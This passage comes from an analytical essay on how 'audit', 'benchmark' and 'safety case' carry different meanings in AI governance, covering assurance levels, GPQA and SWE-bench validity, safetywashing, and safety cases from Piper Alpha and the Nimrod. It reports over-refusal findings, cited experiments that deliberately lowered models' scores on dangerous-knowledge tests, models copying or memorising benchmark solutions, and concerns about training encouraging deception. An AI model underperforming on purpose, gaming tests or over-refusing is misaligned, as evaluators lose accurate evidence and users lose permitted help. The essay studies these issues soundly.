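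The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2 they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company. At AAL-4 they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

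The grades would improve on the word "audit" alone, from which readers can't tell how deeply anyone looked. Today developers usually grant deeper access through contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the result.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise, that there are too few qualified auditors, and that a finding could become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. They also worry about auditors who depend on payments from the companies they examine, so they propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and an oversight body modelled on the one Congress created after Enron.

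Deciding what to audit against is a harder problem. A financial auditor can point to a published rule that a company has broken. For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues would use regulations, industry practice and the company's own policies, but regulations are few and industry practice is still forming. Much would therefore depend on what the company had promised, and a company that promised little could pass more easily.

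The levels are also easy to misread. They express how much confidence to place in an auditor's findings, so an AAL-2 audit could find that a company's security is terrible. If the company announces only that it "achieved AAL-2", many readers will take it for a safety rating. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that already test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and stand to gain from a larger market for audits. That is no reason to dismiss the proposal, but people without such a stake should help write the standards.

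### Who knows that the meanings differ

Most researchers who write about audits know that the word is ambiguous. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues distinguished their meaning from the accountants'. In 2021, Vecchione and colleagues complained that people were calling almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. Wright and colleagues write "disparate impact audit" instead of the city's term, "bias audit", because audits under the law measure one kind of bias against a few groups. The study of the Dutch algorithm lists disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor among the field's practical obstacles. These groups knowingly use "audit" as a boundary object, and they can argue about access or independence because each knows roughly what the others want from an audit.

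City officials also knew that "bias audit" had no settled meaning. By Mayuga's account, her department had to define the term after the council had required such an audit. It consulted auditors, businesses and civil rights advocates, and produced a definition precise enough to base calculations on. This gave experts a common procedure but did not make clear to the public how little that procedure covered.

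When the law took effect, one news outlet reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "is free from racial and gender bias". A job applicant who had read that report and then found an impact ratio of 0.75 on an employer's website would naturally assume that the tool had failed its audit, and would have no way of knowing that a tool could not fail this audit.

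## Benchmark: research yardstick, security baseline or public standard

Benchmark scores, like New York's impact ratios, are easy to mistake for grades, especially since researchers, security staff and policymakers use "benchmark" in different ways.

Surveyors first used the word "benchmark" for a horizontal groove they cut into a wall or rock to support a levelling rod, so that they could later measure heights from the same point. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, traces how the word came to mean any reference point for comparison. Computer engineers adopted it for standard programs used to compare the speed of machines, and AI researchers followed them.

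In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In network security, it is often a list of recommended settings, which a computer either has or lacks. In policy papers, it means something closer to an agreed standard that a responsible company should meet. Depending on their field, readers could therefore take "did well on the benchmark" to mean that a model ranked high, passed or met a public standard.

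### Scores without a theory

In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, complained that most people working on speech recognition behaved like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers. Laboratories usually tested their systems on their own recordings, so a funder could hardly tell which system was better or whether the field was advancing.

In the mid-1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, began to fund speech recognition in a new way. The groups it paid worked on a common task. The government agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped distribute the training recordings, kept the test recordings back and scored the results. In one early task, systems had to transcribe spoken questions about naval ships, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The score was the word error rate:

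word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*

Here *N* is the number of words the person spoke, *S* the number the system got wrong, *D* the number it left out and *I* the number it added. If someone says "show me ships in the gulf" and the system writes "show me chips in gulf", it gets one of the six words wrong and leaves out another, so the error rate is 33 percent. The government also ran competitions in extracting facts from military messages and in searching large collections of documents.

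Researchers could calculate a word error rate without agreeing on how speech works. A linguist who wrote pronunciation rules and a statistician who counted sound patterns might each think the other's approach hopeless, but both could see whose error rate was lower. The physicists Galison described had likewise accepted the same measurements of the electron while disagreeing about what mass was.

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argue that this intervention changed all of AI research. Earlier researchers had judged progress by peer review and theoretical agreement, and by the 1980s their funders had lost patience. Benchmarks gave the field a clear sign of progress and let newcomers contribute quickly. But Koch and Peterson think benchmarks also narrowed the field, because researchers had little reason to explore ideas that would not soon raise a score. Eriksson and colleagues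 also cite Koch and Peterson's warning that academics may come to depend on companies' computing infrastructure if they accept benchmarks that need large amounts of data as the measure of good work.

Will Orr and Edward Kang, whom the same review cites, compare benchmarking to a sport. The comparison explains much of benchmarking's success, because researchers can rank models on a shared test without a theory of intelligence, just as athletes can race over the same distance without a theory of fitness. It also explains why companies like benchmarks, which Orr and Kang call a "technological spectacle" for marketing AI.

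For a long time, flaws in benchmarks did limited harm because researchers mainly wanted to compare methods. In the Stanford University policy brief *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training methods that did better on ImageNet tended to produce better models for other tasks too. A mislabelled photograph usually affected rival methods' scores about equally, so it seldom changed which method scored highest. According to the brief, people now use benchmarks to judge the models themselves and treat a score as a sign of how useful a model will be in the real world, often without evidence that the two are correlated.

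### Settings that pass or fail

The best-known security benchmarks come from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit. It publishes more than 100 CIS Benchmarks, each a list of recommended settings for a product such as an operating system, a database or a web browser. A benchmark for a Linux server, for example, recommends blocking remote logins as "root", the account with unlimited powers. It also gives the reason for the recommendation, a way to check the setting and instructions for changing it.

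An administrator passes or fails each item, and software can turn the results into a percentage. Unlike a machine learning score, this percentage is the share of the recommended precautions that the administrator has taken. Administrators can reach 100 percent by following the instructions, and they aren't competing to get there first.

The two communities also want different results from a benchmark. A security benchmark has succeeded when every machine passes, whereas a machine learning benchmark is no longer useful by that point, because the best systems' scores are too close to tell the systems apart. Researchers call such a benchmark "saturated". *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that nearly half of 60 language model benchmarks had saturated, and that older ones were more likely to have done so.

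Volunteers from companies, governments and universities discuss each setting proposed for a CIS list until they reach a consensus. By contrast, a single research group or company may release a machine learning benchmark without anyone else's approval. A security manager who assumes that an AI benchmark reflects a similar consensus will give its score too much authority.

### How a score acquires authority

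The EU's AI Act already gives benchmarks a public role. It sets extra requirements for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and officials may use benchmarks when deciding which models those are. Eriksson and colleagues, who work for the European Commission's research centre, write that benchmarks should also inform the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. The Act does not name a benchmark or set a passing score.

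Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, explain how such scores can acquire authority that nobody formally gave them. They begin with NIST's definition of a documentary standard, an agreed way to carry out a technical process. Experts in the subject develop it, and a recognised professional organisation typically approves and publishes it. Most standards are voluntary, so they have little effect unless the people concerned accept them as legitimate. The International Organization for Standardization tries to earn that acceptance with voting procedures, rules for balancing different interests and policies for handling objections.

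In most industries, the standard comes before the test. Experts agree on how much impact a cycle helmet should absorb, for example, and a laboratory then checks whether a particular helmet does so. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the test has come first and taken the standard's place. Developers of AI benchmarks often work in isolation, with little attention to conflicts of interest or to the people their results will affect. Companies and officials then discuss the scores in the language of standards. People think of standards as neutral, expert and applicable to everyone, so they come to think of benchmarks the same way. Abdu and Jacobs call this confusion the standards metaphor.

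On this account, AI companies gain most from it. A company that writes its own tests for child safety, bias and election misinformation begins to look like an authority on all three, while specialists in civil rights, privacy and consumer protection lose influence. The company can also choose which tests to report, since nobody has agreed on which are appropriate. If officials accept the scores as a form of governance, the company has a good argument against further regulation.

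Abdu and Jacobs support this by interpreting selected statements, some of which can be read differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI testing was "in its infancy" compared with the testing of cars and aeroplanes, and that the government should fund research on measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation. But Amodei said the money would help make a testing and auditing regime "actually effective", which suggests that he wanted one. A statement by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, is better evidence. The foundation describes benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers", and warns that whichever nation sets "AI measurement standards" will have significant influence over the industry.

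One can reply that standards and tests have long developed together. In the 1980s computer makers advertised speed with figures that buyers could not easily compare. In 1988 several of them founded a consortium, now called SPEC, to agree on test programs and on rules for running them and reporting the results. The benchmark was itself the standard, and it was written by the companies with the most to gain from a good score. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge much of this history, including that standards have also served as marketing tools, that critics have long complained of industry's influence over them, and that since about the 1980s small groups of firms have often bypassed wider deliberation.

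Abdu and Jacobs want meaningful standards to come before evaluations. That may be unrealistic for a new technology. DARPA's contractors could not have agreed in advance on how accurate a speech recogniser ought to be, because nobody knew what was possible, and years of scores helped them find out. But a contractor with a poor word error rate risked little more than its funding. When people use a score to help decide whether to expose the public to a product, somebody has to say beforehand what result would be good enough, and a benchmark's creators have no special right to set that threshold.

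### What a GPQA score can show

Choosing a passing score requires knowing what the test measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. The Stanford brief applies it to AI by separating a criterion, which testers can measure directly, from a construct, which they cannot. Accuracy in arithmetic is a criterion, and intelligence is a construct. A high score on an arithmetic test is good evidence that a model can replace a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

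The brief's main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The name stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", and the questions are called "Google-proof" because a web search does not help much. Experts with doctorates get only about 65 percent right. Salaudeen and colleagues use three increasingly ambitious claims to examine how much a high score proves.

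The most modest claim is that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA mostly supports this claim. Experts chose the questions and, according to the brief, results carry over to other graduate-level tests. The claim also closely matches the test because it does little more than describe it.

A bolder claim is that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised science. The brief calls for more evidence to support this claim, including questions from fields such as medicine and engineering, and questions that require a written answer. A model might recognise the right answer in a list even if it couldn't work it out unaided.

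The boldest claim is that the model has general reasoning ability at a graduate level. Anthropic has credited Claude with "graduate-level reasoning capabilities", and the brief says that some developers base such claims on GPQA. It finds this use of the benchmark largely unsupported. To support the claim, testers would have to cover several kinds of reasoning, compare the results with independent tests, and try problems outside science, such as logical puzzles.

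Salaudeen and colleagues call their own scoring of these claims subjective. They criticize the inference from this test to general reasoning ability, which a model might well have and other evidence could establish. Their criticism also shows that a benchmark's validity depends on the claim it is used to support, since the same 448 questions can be good evidence for a claim in a product description but weak evidence for one in a press release.

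### Safety scores that follow capability

Safety researchers have also used GPQA. Its creators hoped its difficulty would help researchers study scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether benchmarks meant for such safety research measure anything besides a model's general ability.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the single weighted total that best captured the differences between the models. This total, which they called the capabilities score, accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. When there are no ties,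 the formula for this measure, Spearman's correlation, is:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models are in the same order on both lists except for one swapped pair of neighbours, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. The correlation ranges from 100 percent for identical orders to −100 percent for opposite orders.

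Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models looked safer.

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
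| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with general ability about as closely as mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate with each other (81.5 percent). A company could improve its results on both benchmarks just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues named the risk "safetywashing", which means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

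Ren and colleagues found that some safety benchmarks measured something other than general capability. More capable models tended to flatter users more, so reducing flattery would require something other than greater capability. Most of the bias tests correlated only weakly with capability. One exception was the part of BBQ whose questions contain enough information to settle the answer, where scores had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability. BBQ included these questions only for comparison with the ambiguous ones, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported higher performance on them as a safety result.

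A safety benchmark can still measure a real benefit when its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that knows more may repeat fewer falsehoods, and its users benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research as work whose effects are separable from general progress, which is a reasonable way to decide what research to fund. But a safety engineer who has to approve a product would care more about whether it hurts fewer people.

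Two years later, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings from the 48 benchmarks that gave usable results. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. Benchmarks labelled "bias", "refusal" or "safety detection" often ranked models differently from others with the same label, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. Among capability benchmarks, those labelled "reasoning" agreed with those labelled "knowledge" about as well as with one another, so the two labels may not refer to distinguishable abilities.

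The scoring method also mattered. Some benchmarks use another AI model to grade the answers, while others use a program to check them against a key. In a comparison of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

Desai and colleagues examined BBQ accuracy, which is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must identify who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore report a reduction in bias when its model had mainly improved at reasoning.

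Tests of refusal and over-refusal worked together as their designers intended. Models that scored well at refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on over-refusal tests, which count how often a model turns down harmless ones. A company that publishes only the refusal score can make an overly cautious model look the safest.

Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement as proof of bad benchmarks, because "bias" may cover several things that vary independently. A regulator would still have trouble with the label. Two companies could both report low bias from respectable tests and have measured different properties. (The critics in this field are not entirely independent of one another. Jacobs worked on both this study and the essay on standards, and two other members of the team helped write the Stanford brief.)

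### What the reviews found

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to find out how common such problems are. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark.

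About 78 percent of the articles defined what they were measuring. Of those definitions, 47.8 percent were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness", which have many possible definitions or no clear one. Even a precise definition of such a concept cannot make other teams agree on it. Only 53.4 percent of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

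About 38 percent of the benchmarks also took questions from convenient existing sources, such as human examinations, which can introduce unintended peculiarities. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles awkward ones.

The review is a good guide to published research, but it leaves out the private tests that companies run before a release. Assigning its categories also required judgement, and when two reviewers read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The figure of 47.8 percent is therefore approximate.

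Eriksson and colleagues collected about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the faults of benchmarks, starting with one influential article and following its references and later citations. More than half had appeared since 2023. Because the team looked for criticism, the collection cannot show what share of benchmarks is faulty, but it does show that people in very different disciplines had noticed similar problems. The review groups these problems under nine headings, including poor documentation, commercial incentives, narrow coverage and cheating.

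One of its cases involves a model that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. In most of the positive images, the patient already had a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, and the model had learned to detect the tube. Its performance fell by more than 20 percent when researchers removed those images. In another case, from 2023, GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from a programming contest site if they had appeared before 5 September 2021, but solved none of the later ones. Its training data probably included the older problems and their answers. AI researchers call this contamination. The review cites a survey of 30 models in which the developers of only nine reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

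### Retiring SWE-bench

SWE-bench, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, fell out of use in 2026 because of contamination and faulty questions. Researchers released it in 2023, using bug reports and feature requests from 12 public software projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if its code passes tests it cannot see, most of them written by the programmers who fixed the original problem.

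Some SWE-bench problems had vague descriptions or unfair tests, so OpenAI paid software engineers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three engineers independently examining each one. In August 2024 OpenAI published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, a name that suggested the flaws had been fixed. AI companies began to quote scores on it whenever they released a model.

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the questions were at fault. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these problems. In one, the hidden tests required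 a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

That percentage applies to the 138 hard problems, so it amounts to about 82 of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most 83.6 percent, and the leading models were already close to that. Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. When OpenAI probed one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

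In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor. The best result on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Models could still score 80 percent because some of the broken tests accepted incomplete repairs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

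These decisions were sensible, and OpenAI published enough detail for others to examine its reasons. They also show how informal the arrangement is. OpenAI selected the questions, competed on them, judged them unsound, chose a replacement and then rejected that too, all without needing agreement from the other companies that used the scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a research organisation that runs its own tests, now has the label "Flawed" beside the benchmark's name. A standards body would have had to consult its members before withdrawing a standard, which would have taken longer but produced one decision for everyone.

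Researchers disagree about the remedy. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new problems for testing models, and its first audit also recommended keeping them private. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that expert curation helped benchmarks last longer but keeping the test data private made no clear difference. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, blames pass-or-fail scoring for much of the trouble. Adjacent scores in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the error in its tests, and Hu argues that harder questions would only postpone the problem. Hu proposes graded credit for how well each solution works. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that nobody should trust a ranking without an audit trail that includes audit results, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner set of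 questions.

### When officials rely on the score

OpenAI used these scores for safety as well as marketing. It tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, and acknowledges that flawed tests can make safety cases misleading. The two faults in SWE-bench Verified distort scores in opposite directions. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, which mainly harms customers who pay for ability they do not get. If unfair tests make the model look less capable than it is, someone judging whether it could carry out a cyberattack might underestimate the danger.

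Researchers could tolerate both faults for years, since they wanted to know which method was ahead. An unfair question that every model fails lowers all the scores and leaves the order unchanged. But an official deciding whether a model is above a limit needs the score itself to be right. Suppose a rule applied to any model able to solve 85 percent of SWE-bench Verified. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible, no model could reach the limit honestly.

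Regulation can also reverse the incentive to do well. In a research contest every developer wants a high score, so competitors have reason to look for cheating that raises scores. A developer who would face extra duties if its model showed a dangerous capability might prefer a low score. Eriksson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers lowered leading models' scores on tests of dangerous knowledge while preserving their scores on harmless subjects.

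Laws also last longer than benchmarks. If European lawmakers had written SWE-bench Verified into the AI Act in 2024, officials would have been enforcing a measure that its creator abandoned 18 months later. Lawmakers avoided this problem by referring only to benchmarks in general, but they left open which tests count and who decides. Those questions are now left largely to official standards work.

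As a partial solution, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest requiring developers to state which claims their tests are meant to support, and why the tests are valid evidence for those claims, before anyone deploys an AI system in a critical field such as healthcare. A hospital could then see that a model had answered multiple-choice questions about medicine, and ask how that was relevant to its patients. The developer would have to answer with an argument as well as a number, as safety engineers have required of operators for decades.

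## Safety case: from nuclear plants and oil platforms to AI companies

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The people responsible for the system write it, and a regulator or another sceptical reader decides whether to accept it. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety cases later spread to oil platforms, military aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and AI researchers took up the idea in 2024.

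The usual alternative to a safety case is a rulebook, which suits equipment that many firms build in much the same way. It works less well for a reactor or platform with an unusual design, because the people who wrote the rules may never have considered what could go wrong with it. A government that relies on safety cases instead sets a goal, and each operator has to explain how its own plant will meet it.

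### Piper Alpha and the duty to explain

Offshore oil adopted safety cases after the 1988 disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. On 6 July, maintenance workers removed a safety valve from a pump and sealed the gap with a temporary cover. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when another one failed. Gas leaked out and exploded. The platform's fire walls could not withstand a blast, and neighbouring platforms fed the fire by continuing to pump oil into the shared pipelines.

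Piper Alpha had a system of written permits to prevent this kind of mistake, but staff had become careless with it, and government inspectors had not noticed. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. Since then, an operator has needed the regulator to accept its safety case before it can run a platform in British waters.

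AI researchers most often quote the definition in a 2007 standard from Britain's Ministry of Defence. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. An aircraft that is safe for patrolling the sea may therefore need a new argument before it flies over a desert.

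The ministry also expects engineers to start the document with the first designs and revise it until they take the system out of service. They first list hazards, or potential sources of harm, and estimate the risk of each from how likely and how severe the harm would be. They eliminate the hazards they can and reduce the risk from the others. A named person, the risk owner, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. British regulators generally expect that risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

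### A small example

Suppose that a factory wants to install a metal press with a hinged guard. The central part of its safety case might look like this:

- Claim: the press will not crush an operator's hand during normal work in this factory.
- Argument: the press cannot close while the guard is open, because opening the guard cuts the power. If the switch on the guard breaks, the power also goes off.
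- Evidence: the circuit diagram, the results of 10,000 test cycles and the maintenance log.

If the factory supplied only the claim and the evidence, a reviewer would have to guess why 10,000 cycles showed that the press was safe. A written argument lets the reviewer challenge the reasoning. For example, operators in a hurry might tape the switch down, and then the press could close with the guard open, however well it had done in the tests. If the engineers write the argument while they are still designing the press, they can choose a switch that is hard to tape down, but once the press is on the factory floor, they may only be able to add a warning sign.

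Real safety cases can contain hundreds of linked claims, so engineers often draw them as diagrams. One common method is Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Another, Goal Structuring Notation, starts with a top-level goal and divides it into smaller goals until each one rests on a piece of evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

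### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely escaped and reached a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod. The original aircraft had a hot duct close to its fuel system, and engineers later extended the ducting and added equipment for refuelling in flight. Somebody who looked at the whole aircraft might have seen how these changes together increased the danger. But the people who wrote the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they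 treated the task as paperwork. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards open and did not make this clear to the ministry when it handed the work over. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the result without examining it properly.

Feakins and colleagues take from the Nimrod review the idea of "paper safety", a document that only confirms what everybody already believes. Michael Power made a similar complaint about audits, though here the consequences were much worse than a misleading certificate. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended that they be shorter and written by the people who operate the aircraft, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the name no longer implied that the aircraft was safe. The ministry did not adopt the new name.

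Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more basic objection in 2011. She argued that people who have to make a case for safety will look for evidence of safety and explain away evidence of danger, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to try to show that a system is unsafe instead. She also found little solid evidence that safety cases reduce accidents in the industries that use them.

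The Nimrod's safety case failed in just the way Leveson described, which supports her first point. But that failure can't show that rulebooks work better, and Piper Alpha burned under detailed rules and inspections. Her second point matters more for AI, since AI researchers borrowed the safety case largely because of its record in other industries.

### The move to AI

In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues made an early and influential proposal for AI safety cases. They noted that six British industries already used safety cases, and defined one as a reasoned explanation of why a system is "unlikely to cause significant harm" where its developer plans to deploy it. They focused on catastrophes, which they described as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A developer could argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent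 one, or that the model can be trusted to behave well. For systems too advanced for people to assess, they suggested that the developer might eventually rely on the judgement of other, trustworthy AI systems.

Marie Buhl and colleagues followed in October with a paper on how companies and governments could use such cases. They cited the ministry's 2007 standard and its use in aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledged that there was "still little clarity" about what a frontier AI safety case would look like.

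Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme that year, and its staff helped write several templates. One shows how a developer might argue that a model cannot give meaningful help with cyberattacks. The developer lists ways an attacker might use the model, chooses test tasks to represent them, and links the results to the main claim. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing severe risks. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, both written by large international groups, used the definitions from Clymer and Buhl.

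Officials could ask for a safety case without first deciding which tests every company should run. Because the term included the word "safety", companies could also offer a safety case as a reason to release a model.

### The objection from York

Feakins and colleagues work at the University of York, where Tim Kelly set out Goal Structuring Notation in his 1999 doctoral thesis. They contrast established safety assurance practice with what they call "alignment safety cases", the newer kind that AI safety researchers write. Clymer and Buhl both justified borrowing the method on the grounds that safety-critical industries already used it. Feakins and colleagues reply that if AI researchers leave out the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' experience is no longer a reason to expect the method to work for AI.

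Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of the safety case. Clymer's team wrote about a "deployment window" and focused on the decision to release a finished model. The developer tests the model, fails to find serious danger and argues that release is safe. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into engines are only one part of the argument. For an AI model, the earlier decisions might include removing information about chemical and biological weapons from the training data. Managers might also consider, before building a new type of model, whether people would still be able to follow its reasoning.

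Feakins and colleagues also object to how AI researchers construct their arguments. In the cyberattack template, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument between them, like the metal press presented with test results and no explanation. A reader can see that the model failed some tasks but has to infer why this rules out attacks that nobody thought to test. Although they give only this one example, and the rest of the template does divide its main claim into smaller ones, the missing step comes where the developer knows least.

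Feakins and colleagues' third objection is to risk cases. Clymer's team suggested that regulators review a risk case alongside each safety case, and the International AI Safety Report repeated the suggestion. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases.

The two sides seem to mean different things by "risk case". Haddon-Cave proposed it as a new name for a better safety case. Clymer's team meant an opposing argument that the system is too dangerous, so that the reviewer hears both sides, as a court would. This is close to what Leveson wanted. The ministry's rejection of Haddon-Cave's idea is therefore weak evidence against Clymer's team's proposal. Feakins and colleagues have a stronger point when they say that Clymer's team explained the proposal too briefly.

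Several other objections from Feakins and colleagues also concern borrowed words. One AI paper proposes a "national security safety case", although safety engineers and security specialists have usually kept their arguments separate. Security raises a different problem, because an attacker might study the safety case to find out which parts nobody inspects. Clymer's team suggested turning successful arguments into fixed standards, whereas British regulators adopted safety cases partly because fixed standards could not keep up with varied designs. AI researchers also tend to limit their safety cases to catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goals becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. They point out that a model's flattery could cause users psychological harm well below that threshold.

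Feakins and colleagues' best evidence that the loose borrowing has misled people is a paper by Dillon Bowen and colleagues arguing that AI companies should test models both with and without safeguards. Bowen's team took the ministry's standards to mean that a developer need only confirm "a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". Safety engineers would say this describes the Nimrod's failure. Feakins and colleagues think Bowen's team may have got this impression from the AI versions. If so, "safety case" was a counterfeit boundary object for Bowen's team, who criticised the established practice without realising that its practitioners meant something else by the term.

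### How far the old methods fit

AI researchers never presented their safety cases as finished, and often put "sketch", "template" or "example" in the title. In 2025 Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the UK institute published a list of open problems, including what the top-level claim should be, which notation to use and whether current training methods encourage models to deceive people. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Hilton's team and Buhl's both briefly discuss earlier stages of development. Clymer's team had also said that developers could adapt its framework to decide whether to continue training.

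The novelty of AI partly answers the complaint about timing. An engineer can explain why a thicker fan blade is more likely to survive a bird strike, but an AI developer that removes documents about pathogens from the training data cannot calculate how much this reduces the chance of a dangerous answer. The developer has to test the finished model to find out, so the safety argument will depend more on tests than it does in aviation. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's mathematical methods would work poorly on systems this complex.

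The "levels" in AI companies' safety frameworks have been compared to the safety integrity levels that engineers assign to safeguards. Under the main international standard for those, a level 2 safeguard that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shut-off valve, must fail less than once in 100 times, and a level 3 safeguard less than once in 1,000. The AI levels mostly describe how dangerous a model's abilities are and what kinds of protection it needs, without an agreed failure rate for the protection.

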